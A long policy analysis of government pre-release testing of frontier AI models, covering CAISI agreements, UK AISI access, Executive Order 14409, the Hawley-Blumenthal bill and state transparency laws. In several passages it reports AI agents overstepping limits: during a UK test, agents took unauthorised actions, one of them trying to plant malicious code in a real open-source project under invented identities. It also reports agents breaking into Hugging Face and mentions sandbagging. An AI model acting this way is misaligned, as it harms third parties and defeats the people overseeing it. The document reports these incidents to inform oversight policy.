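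OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under a White House accord in September. The programme came after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. It weakens any claim that source code and training data are too sensitive for any outsider to see. A developer could still argue that a government poses different risks from a contractor. For example, a government can pass material between agencies and may later regulate the company. Those risks justify confidentiality protection and limits on use, which a government can offer, more than they justify denying it access.

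### The 2026 agreements and the end of publication

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its older partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. The new agreements brought the number of major American developers in the programme to five, including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

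NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. Developers "frequently" supplied models with reduced or removed safeguards. Experts from across the government could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings. The word "frequently" implies that some developers did not reduce safeguards every time, but the announcement doesn't identify those that declined or list the models tested.

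The announcement disappeared from the Commerce Department's website within a week. The link first led to an error message and later to CAISI's own site, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Officials gave no immediate explanation. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* connects the removal to a struggle over AI policy among the Commerce Department, the intelligence agencies and officials friendlier to the industry. That is plausible, but the timing alone doesn't establish it. Deleting a web page also doesn't cancel an agreement, and NIST had already emailed out the full text.

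CAISI then stopped publishing its findings. On 26 June, Senator Budd wrote to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, about reports that officials had ordered CAISI to stop (Senator Budd's office, 2026). The reported order came soon after the president signed Executive Order 14409, which keeps testing before release voluntary. According to Gizmodo, the Wall Street Journal had named Cairncross as one of the officials who gave the order, and CAISI was expected to keep evaluating models internally.

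The institutes published their methods in the o1 report, so anyone could see that the tested version had faults and discount the scores accordingly. Without such reports, the public can no longer tell whether CAISI received a working model, how long it had for testing, or what it failed to find. Developers may be more willing to share sensitive material with a tester that never publishes, but redacting the reports would protect that material and withhold less from the public.

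CAISI also has few resources to make use of deeper access if developers offered it. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent head, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Two former officials told the AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration could soften the centre's findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more money and influence. The informal reporting also makes it harder for developers to know which office receives their secrets.

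### Britain's access to Mythos 5.1

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has more money than its American counterpart but depends on foreign companies for the models it tests. It says it ran several pre-release tests in its first year, and by 2026 developers were letting it run tests with their cyber safeguards turned off. In one such test, involving Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, the institute gave AI agents internet access and counted the actions that went beyond what it had authorised.

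*Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of them. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade its maintainer to accept the change. The maintainer rejected the code, and investigators found no harm outside the test.

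The exercise shows what the agents could attempt, but it doesn't predict how often customers would see such behaviour. UK AISI cautioned that the set-up did not reflect commercial use. The 122 runs also involved more than one model, so 10 in 122 is not a failure rate for Mythos 5. Testing with reduced safeguards is itself risky: in this exercise, the agent reached a real project and a stranger had to stop it. Anthropic acknowledged failures in both its security controls and the model's behaviour, and paused some outside cyber evaluations.

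Anthropic launched the next version, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September 2026 without letting UK AISI test it first. The Financial Times reported that similar American organisations did get access, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. IT Pro describes this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. The Cabinet Office replied that UK AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release the previous week.

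The institute could still use Claude Fable 5.1, which has the same underlying model and was available to the public. But Fable blocks some of the cybersecurity and biology work that Mythos allows for vetted researchers, so a tester would learn little from a Fable refusal about what the underlying model can do.

UK AISI also lost the chance to check whether Anthropic had fixed the problem the earlier test exposed. In Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of runs, down from roughly 80 per cent for Mythos 5. Anthropic warned that these figures do not predict real-world behaviour. A British test could have compared the two models independently while Anthropic could still change the safeguards before launch.

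It is unclear why Anthropic held the model back. Anthropic told UK AISI that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, according to a letter from the institute described in The Indian Express article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. This only partly explains the decision, because Anthropic had also restricted Mythos 5 to selected American organisations but still let UK AISI test it. In June, the US government had temporarily restricted exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which may have made the company more cautious.

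Later in September, the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold new models back from British testers. It wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). That order makes some sense if a model can find weaknesses in government networks. But UK AISI tests models for the same dangers, and a delay could leave it no time to test them before release.

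The administration dropped the request in October after British lobbying. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, but he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In an interview described in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, he was confident that the access would continue. He also said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

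## The 2026 executive order and its unpublished framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, four weeks after CAISI announced its new testing agreements. The order created a second route for developers to share unreleased models with the government, with national security agencies in charge. Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* says the order was prompted by alarm over Anthropic's Mythos, which could expose weaknesses in the computer systems of banks and hospitals. An early draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, while companies wanted 14. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* credits David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI czar, with securing a 30-day window and keeping the scheme voluntary. Neither article mentions bargaining over what developers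 would hand over.

### What section 3 offers the government

Section 3 of the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) covers unreleased models in less than a page of the Federal Register. Section 3(b) directs officials to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government "access to covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. The developer and the government choose those partners together, and the partners use the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

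The order doesn't define access, so both a login to a chat interface and a copy of the weights on a government server would count. It also doesn't list any material that a developer may withhold. Developers hardly need such a list, since they can refuse any request in a voluntary scheme, but without one officials are free to ask for anything. The wording can naturally be read to mean that the offer covers only models, which would include the weights but exclude training data and user records. However, the text has too little detail to support that reading firmly.

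Lawyers and congressional researchers treated the question as open. *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm WilmerHale, advised clients that the scope of materials and the handling of weights and trade secrets would "require careful negotiation". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that participating companies might face more probing questions about model architecture, training data and red-team results.

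The order makes access subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements". These requirements protect confidentiality without excluding anything from access, and they make most sense if officials receive something sensitive. The word "appropriate" leaves the details to the framework. Under Section 5, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a developer whose secrets leaked would have to rely on a contract or another law.

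The confidentiality conditions also apply only to covered models. Officials presumably have to test a model before deciding whether it is covered, and the order sets no such conditions for that earlier testing, though the framework may.

The order doesn't state that the 30 days are for testing. An agency could spend them using the model to find flaws in its own networks, and section 2 separately directs officials to help agencies and infrastructure operators obtain covered models for cyber defence. The period is also tied to the model's release to trusted partners, which may come well before its public release. A developer could keep changing the model between the two releases, and the order doesn't provide for the government to examine it again.

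### How the National Security Agency decides which models are covered

The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Under section 3(a), its director decides whether a model is covered, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of the federal cyber defence agency and, where appropriate, other defence officials. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has a consulting role in designing the process, but the order doesn't list it among those the NSA must consult on the decision.

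Whether a model qualifies under the order depends on classified tests of "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold set by officials. A model that excelled at designing pathogens but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The government may share its assessments with developers "as appropriate", but developers have no published standard for checking their own models beforehand.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, contrasts this with the previous federal threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations in training, which a developer could calculate before training began. She acknowledges that the measure was crude, because later fine-tuning can make a model more dangerous with little extra computing. A test of ability matches the risk better, but a developer may not learn that its model is covered until it has given the government some access.

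Section 3(c) forbids reading section 3 as authority for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". An official therefore can't cite section 3 to require a developer to hand over a copy of the weights before releasing a model. Sacks and Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, had pushed for this language, according to Axios. But the clause limits only section 3, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. These include export control, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic the same month.

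### What is known about the August framework

Officials finished the framework by the order's deadline of 1 August. A White House official confirmed this without giving details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the government later identified the document in a lawsuit as a seven-page file called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. Only the document's title, date and length are public.

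Reports of the framework's contents come from unnamed people who described what companies heard at a White House meeting on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* gives the fullest account and is the source for most of the right-hand column below.

| Subject | Text of the executive order | Press reports on the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Advanced cyber capabilities above a threshold that officials set | Closed-source, state-of-the-art and a national security risk |
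| Open models | Not mentioned | Exempt |
| Version supplied | Not specified | As close to public release as possible |
| Security | "Appropriate" requirements | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |
| Reviewers | NSA director decides coverage | Officials from several agencies |
| Code, data and system prompts | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The preference for near-final versions should help testers avoid faulty copies like the version of o1 that the American and British institutes received. It also leaves the developer less time to fix any problems the testers find.

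A second outlet also reported the exemption for open models, citing three people familiar with the policy (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). But the exemption may not last. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported on the same day that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models.

Exempting open models makes some sense while they trail the best closed ones, and the government can download their weights once they are public. But nobody can recall published weights, whereas the developer of a closed model can still correct it or switch it off after release. A review before release is therefore more valuable for an open model than for a closed one of equal ability. The exemption also appears to let a developer that plans to publish its weights avoid the review, however capable the model. The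 order alone would not have allowed this, because it covers models based on their cyber ability and doesn't distinguish open models from closed ones.

### Whether "stored" means that weights change hands

Axios reported that models "would be stored in high-security environments" during the review. Storing a model means storing its weights, so if those environments belong to the government, the developer has to hand over a copy. If they belong to the developer, the phrase may only describe a security standard that the company must meet while officials use the model remotely. Axios also reported limits on employees' access without specifying whose employees. Limits on the company's own staff would suggest that the model stays with the company.

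The model may have to leave the developer's ordinary servers for classified tests, because officials can't send secret questions there. But the developer could run it in a facility cleared for secret work and keep control of the weights. WilmerHale's lawyers thought in June that a transfer of the weights was possible, but their advice doesn't show that one has taken place. No public source establishes whether the tests require one.

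No text or leak reported by early November names any material that developers may withhold. The accord that six AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September is public, but Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page about internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed as unknown which models were covered and who had access to the framework.

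### How voluntary the scheme is

In June, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to disable access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States, according to The National. Anthropic complied, but said the department had cited a vague risk that someone could compromise the models, and that it had received no evidence of a jailbreak leading to a harmful result. De Mooy describes the result as a nineteen-day shutdown that affected every downstream customer.

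Later that month, OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to the government before releasing it. At the government's request, the company then limited the model to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials. OpenAI called this a short-term step while it worked with the administration on the framework. It released the model more widely about two weeks later. The order has no rule for when the 30-day period starts or what happens when it ends, so OpenAI had no deadline it could hold the government to.

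Anthropic faced a compulsory restriction under export controls, not under Executive Order 14409, while OpenAI agreed to a request. No one has reported that the government demanded weights, code or training data in either case. It pressed the companies over who could use the models. The cases therefore don't show that a developer would suffer for withholding a particular material, but they do show that the government can limit a company's sales while the company decides how to respond. Lawyers writing on Mondaq suggest that participation may prove "closer to de facto mandatory in practice". That seems right for the largest developers, although WilmerHale is correct that the order gives the government no veto over a launch.

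Records from the lawsuit support this view. According to Bot Mutiny, the government is withholding 28 emails and letters to AI laboratories that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The earliest is dated 25 June, more than a month before the framework was complete. The government says it took the partners' names from confidential customer lists submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House office that coordinates cyber policy. These lists, which are of no use for testing a model, are the only kind of company material that officials are shown in the public record to have received through this process.

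In September, ONCD also asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold new models back from UK AISI, a request that has since been dropped. Politico reported that a senior official called this the policy for every new frontier model, according to the Greek outlet Enikos in *ΗΠΑ*. If every model had to undergo American testing before British testing, a developer that declined the American review would also have to give up the British one.

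The best evidence that the scheme is voluntary would be a major developer that declined to take part and still released its model on time without trouble. Such a developer may exist, but CBS News notes that neither the companies nor the administration has to disclose who participated. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra and found the process "productive".

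### The dispute over secrecy

The White House had no plans to publish the framework when it met the companies in August, Forlini (2026) reported. Three days later, the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). On 1 September it sued ONCD and three other bodies, according to its article *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the first response was 132 pages, almost all of them blanked out.

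The two sides reached an agreement in September, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government then declined to produce the key documents. In a letter of 30 October, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. The only record it linked to the scheme's legal authority was a draft executive order written nine days before Trump signed the final version. Protect Democracy argues that the scheme has no legal authority. That matters less if participation is truly voluntary, because the government would need a statute to compel a company to hand over a model, but not to accept one that a company offers.

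The Daily Signal reports that defenders of the secrecy cite national security and note that the document is still changing. The security argument is convincing for the tests themselves. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to do well or badly on them, and a foreign intelligence service could learn which attacks most worry American agencies. Protecting the customer lists is also reasonable on commercial grounds. In its October letter, the government claimed FOIA exemptions for national security and confidential business information.

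In August, a White House official said the administration would not necessarily publish something just because it was unclassified, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian account of Axios's reporting. That remark is hard to reconcile with the national security claim, because the FOIA exemption for national security applies only to properly classified information. Officials may have classified the framework later, or the official may have been speaking generally. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's claims.

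Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, accepts that there may be good reasons to classify the tests but sees none for hiding how the programme works. De Mooy points to export controls as a precedent. For decades, the government published thresholds for encryption and computer hardware so that companies knew when the rules applied, but kept its assessment methods secret. She proposes doing the same for AI and publishing annual figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended.

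Secrecy also affects competition. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The largest laboratories have read it, but most smaller and open-source developers have not. Semafor reported that some firms may stay out of the review because they know too little about it. A small company can't find out whether it would have to hand over its weights until officials decide to tell it.

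People outside the process also can't judge the exclusions, because they can't read them. The seven pages might bar officials from asking for weights, require developers to supply them, or leave the matter to negotiation. Altman's description of the Astra review as productive doesn't show whether the testers had a version without safeguards or knew which product settings to use. Even De Mooy's five questions for the government don't cover what a developer has to hand over.

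Publishing a list of required and excluded materials would not reveal any test questions. If the government does hold copies of the weights, thieves could learn from the list where to look. That is a fair reason to be vague about custody of the weights, but it doesn't justify hiding the rules on source code, training data or system prompts.

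## The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill with no exclusions

Executive Order 14409 promises confidentiality but doesn't specify what developers have to share. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on 29 September 2025. The bill would let the Department of Energy (DOE) demand a developer's weights, code and training data, and would ban a developer that refused from releasing its model. It exempts no category of material and sets no rules for protecting what the department receives.

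### Who would have to hand over what

The bill covers any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold that federal policy used before 2025. The energy secretary can propose a different definition, but Congress must approve it. A covered developer is anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce, including anyone who takes steps to start a training run. A company that downloads a large published model and retrains it heavily would therefore be covered, even if it had never seen the original training data.

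Each covered developer must take part in a new DOE evaluation programme and provide, on request, the "materials and information necessary to carry out the program". The bill says these "may include" five kinds of material, so officials can also ask for material that isn't listed.

| Material | Position under the bill |
|---|---|
| Model weights | Named |
| Source code | Named |
| Training data | Named |
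| Fine-tuning data | Not named separately, but it is data used to train the system |
| System prompt | Not named, but probably part of the system's "implementation", which is |
| User data | Not named; covered if the developer trained on it, otherwise only if the programme needs it |
| Architecture and training methods | Named |

User data is the hardest of these to classify, because the programme covers so much. Besides loss of control and attacks on infrastructure, DOE would collect data on the likelihood of "a significant erosion" of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. An official who wanted to know whether a model was replacing bookkeepers could reasonably ask what businesses used its predecessor for. The developer could reply that testing a new model doesn't require customers' conversations. The bill has no procedure for settling that dispute, though Casper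 and colleagues consider one essential when outsiders get deep access. A developer could presumably go to court, but it would risk a fine for every day it withheld the data.

The fine is at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* suggests that this would probably stop companies from treating fines as a cost of doing business. But the minimum rate comes to $365 million a year, which a company that had spent billions on a model might be willing to pay.

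The ban on deployment is stronger. "Deploy" means providing access outside the developer's custody, so the ban covers a small trial with a few customers as well as a public launch. It would apparently also cover lending the model to UK AISI.

### Whether developers would need approval

The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that took part in testing and supplied what officials asked for could release a model even if it did terribly in every test. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) nevertheless describes the bill as requiring "testing and approval" before deployment. It quotes Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, who calls the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) is closer to the text. It accepts that DOE would get no direct regulatory power,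 but calls the duty to provide information and the penalty "a de facto regulatory scheme".

Ball's worry still has some basis, because the bill sets no deadline for officials to make requests. If they ask for a developer's entire training dataset on the Friday before a Monday launch, the developer can't lawfully launch until it has complied, which could take weeks, and officials could then ask for something else. A deadline for requests would fix most of this.

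Other readers think the bill acts too late. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), by an author at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk from AI, praises the bill for giving the government "essentially all information about the system" before deployment. But it criticizes the bill for not requiring disclosure before training begins or before a company uses a model internally.

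The text may reach further than that. Developers would have to answer requests whether or not they intend to deploy a model, so DOE could probably ask about a model in internal use, or about a training run once it had passed the threshold. But developers wouldn't have to disclose that such a model existed, so officials would have to find out some other way before they could ask. The objection therefore largely holds in practice.

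### What DOE could do with the material

The bill calls for a "secure" programme and "classified" testing, but it has no clause on where DOE must store a developer's material, who may use it, which other agencies may receive it or when DOE must delete it. If DOE obtained a model's weights to test its hacking ability, the bill wouldn't stop DOE from running the same copy for its own research, passing it to an intelligence agency or keeping it after the programme expires in seven years. DOE is also to arrange independent third-party assessments where feasible, and the bill doesn't restrict what those third parties could see or keep.

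Other laws would give developers some protection. For instance, the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for confidential business information would let DOE refuse a rival's request for the code. But the exemption concerns public release and doesn't stop agencies from sharing the code with each other. The bill also offers developers no compensation if a trade secret leaks.

These gaps are more troubling for developers because the programme also requires DOE to develop options, "including potential nationalization", for managing artificial superintelligence if it seems likely to arise. A developer would be giving its weights and code to the same office that might draw up plans for taking the company over. The bill asks only for options and doesn't authorise a seizure, but a developer would still have good reason to want a written limit on how its material could be used before handing it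 over.

Congress could require DOE to use the weights only for evaluation, keep them on a classified network and delete them afterwards. These limits would not weaken the tests.

### The case for compulsory access

In his office's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), Sen. Josh Hawley complains that AI's risks grow "unchecked and underreported". Blumenthal adds that companies have rushed out products, often without basic testing. A year later, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the two senators told congressional leaders that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough", according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

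These statements explain why the senators want a government tester, but not why it should have weights and training data. They don't mention that a tester who sees only what the developer selects can't verify the developer's claims. A coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, comes close to making this point in a letter to Senate leaders. The coalition objects that voluntary transparency commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (ARI, 2026). It asks for mandatory, independent audits but doesn't mention the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. ARI reported that its president, Brad Carson, had welcomed the bill in 2025 as "a serious attempt" at transparency and accountability.

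The argument is sound for some materials. Searching the training data can confirm that a developer removed hazardous papers, which the developer's own summary can't do. Weights would let DOE retrain a model that seemed to be underperforming, as the testers did in the sandbagging game run by Taylor and colleagues. The argument is weaker for training code, which mostly saves testers time.

Even with the power to compel disclosure, DOE would also still have to rely on the developer. The bill gives officials no power to inspect a company's computers and doesn't require the company to certify that a delivery is complete. DOE could check a set of weights by comparing the model's answers with those of the released product, but it would have a much harder time noticing that a folder was missing from a huge training dataset. The daily fine discourages such omissions only if officials might discover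 them.

### Theft, trade secrets and DOE's capacity

The most detailed criticism is of a different bill. In March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee released a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages that included the same DOE evaluations and the same duty to supply weights, code and data. Ball's think tank, FAI, attacked the draft in *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026). Because the duties are similar, most of FAI's objections apply equally to the Hawley-Blumenthal bill.

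One objection is that every extra copy of the weights gives thieves another target. FAI counts 159 successful intrusions at DOE between 2010 and 2014. It also cites the SolarWinds breach of 2020, in which Russian intelligence got into the department's business networks, and a July 2025 breach by foreign hackers of a plant that makes non-nuclear parts for nuclear weapons. DOE would also hold several companies' models, so a single break-in could expose them all.

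Supporters can answer that DOE already guards nuclear secrets, and that the developers' own security sometimes fails, as the think tank concedes. The SolarWinds example involved business networks, so it is weak evidence of how well DOE protects its classified ones. This answer would be stronger if the bill required DOE to keep weights on a classified network, but as drafted it leaves that choice to the department.

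The think tank also considers a compulsory transfer of trade secrets "a bridge too far". Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, raised a similar objection to another draft bill, the Great American AI Act, which relies on licensed private auditors. He warned that its audits and data-sharing could put "trade secrets and private records" at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. If the industry objects to auditors, it will object far more to giving model weights to a government department.

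Supporters could point to OpenAI's November agreements to show its source code and training data to private evaluators. But OpenAI chose those evaluators and agreed terms with them, while a developer under this bill would have no say over the evaluators or the terms.

DOE's capacity may be the most serious practical problem. The bill provides no new money and gives DOE 90 days from enactment to set up the programme. By then the department would need evaluators, secure storage and people able to search several companies' training data. DOE would make a funding recommendation to Congress only in its plan for permanent oversight, due within 360 days.

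FAI would rather fund CAISI, which already has relationships with the developers, and keep testing voluntary. Biometric Update gives the case for DOE, which runs some of the world's most capable supercomputers and has long experience of national security research. Those advantages would help with running large models in secret, but they don't supply people who know how to test a model for sandbagging, though CAISI is short of resources too.

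Even a well-funded programme would miss some dangers. Daniel Ho of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, quoted in Biometric Update, has urged lawmakers to combine testing before release with reports of harm afterwards. The bill requires DOE to update Congress every year but doesn't require developers to report incidents.

### Open release

The bill explicitly counts publishing an open-source system as deployment, while the White House's unpublished framework reportedly exempts open models. Neither Reason nor FAI mentions this, although the effects could be large.

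The theft objection mostly disappears once a developer publishes its model's weights. Training data is the bigger problem. A university laboratory that retrained a published model above the threshold and posted the result would be a covered developer. If DOE asked for the original training data, the laboratory couldn't supply it. A sensible official wouldn't ask, but the bill doesn't excuse a developer for lacking what officials request.

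The ban would also be hard to enforce against a company in China that put its weights on a public website. American developers would face a restriction that some foreign competitors could ignore. But because nobody can take back published weights, Congress would do better to keep the test and limit the demand for data to what the developer holds.

### The bill's prospects in December 2026

The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day the sponsors introduced it. Legisletter's *S. 2938* showed no later action as of June 2026 and listed two cosponsors, Blumenthal and a Republican from Tennessee. In September, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote. But the House was about to leave until after the November elections, and its Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, had signalled that it would not act on AI before leaving. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold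 (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that separate negotiations over an AI safety bill had also stalled.

Blumenthal continued to argue for binding rules. At a hearing on 30 September, he dismissed the "morally binding" White House accord because companies could decide to stop being bound, according to Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*. Hawley instead used the hearing to promote a plan to make companies liable for harm done by agents they design recklessly, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Liability might make a developer test more carefully, but it wouldn't give a government tester anything to examine before release.

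Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their Senate majority from January at 56–44, four votes short of the 60 that most legislation needs there. If the bill has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January, it will expire and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

They would then be competing with proposals that give the work to other agencies. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published principles in October that include a federal testing role, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). She would also require developers to report serious incidents promptly, which the Hawley-Blumenthal bill doesn't do. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*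 (2026) describes two more proposals. Under Senator Mark Warner's plan, NIST, CAISI's parent agency, would lead testing. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill with 11 cosponsors from both parties, relies on independent auditors.

President Trump could veto any of these. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that Democrats might find some Republican support for AI rules but faced "an uphill battle", partly because Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry.

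## State laws and the FRONTIER Act, which rely on redaction and auditors

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would let a federal department collect a developer's weights, code and data. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require much less, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would set up a national version. Under this approach, developers write documents about their own safety work and publish them with the sensitive passages removed. The Illinois law and the House bill also require outside auditors, who see more than the public does. Officials mostly read the documents they receive and do little testing themselves.

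### California's SB 53

California's *SB 53*, which became law in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to write, follow and publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Developers must also publish a shorter report when they release a new frontier model. They may redact what is necessary to protect their trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws.

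A developer that redacts information has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the original for five years. But the description can leave out details that the redaction is meant to protect. A company that removed the name of a bacterium from a test result could write that it had withheld "details of a biological test" for public safety. The law doesn't require the company to send the original to the state, so officials read the same version as everyone else unless they obtain the full one through an investigation or a lawsuit.

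California receives some reports that the public doesn't. Developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to DLA Piper (2025). The office also receives large developers' summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law exempts these reports from California's public-records act, so rivals and journalists can't get them through records requests. The state may pass incident reports to the federal government, but must first consider the risk to trade secrets and security.

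Developers may keep more information private by leaving it out of their disclosures than by redacting it. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that xAI complies with the California law by publishing a "barebones framework" that describes its practices in general terms, and that the state has no realistic way to demand more. OpenAI and Anthropic named no datasets under AB 2013, the training-data law, although Conventus Law notes that it has no trade-secret exemption. The amount of detail a law requires seems to matter at least as much as what it lets developers remove.

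*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends the Californian approach as a way to gather evidence while the technology changes too fast for detailed rules. Companies choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check the claims. That is a reasonable way to start, but SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification, because it requires no outside audit and gives the state no right to test a model.

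### Where the other states differ

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have let the attorney general ask for a developer's safety protocol with only the redactions that federal law required. Legislators later rewrote the act to resemble California's law. Bullock describes the transparency provisions of all three states' laws as substantially identical, which suggests that this wider access did not survive. New York's Department of Financial Services can still make some rules under the act, so it might be able to demand fuller documents than California can.

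Illinois's SB 315 is the only one of the three laws to require independent audits of large developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. An auditor can compare a redacted framework with what the company does. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their customers the least trouble. He attributes this to a state government's lack of capacity to supervise such a technical programme for companies based elsewhere, rather than to the law's drafting.

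The 2025 versions of two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, dealt mainly with who may act as an auditor. SB 813 proposed private bodies approved by the state, and AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors. Neither bill is a model for deciding which materials a developer may withhold.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action by September beyond referral to two committees. Like the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the bill will expire in early January unless Congress passes it first.

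The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It divides developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers above it in this table.

| Developer | Size over the previous three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents |
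| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish a framework; hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a government-licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

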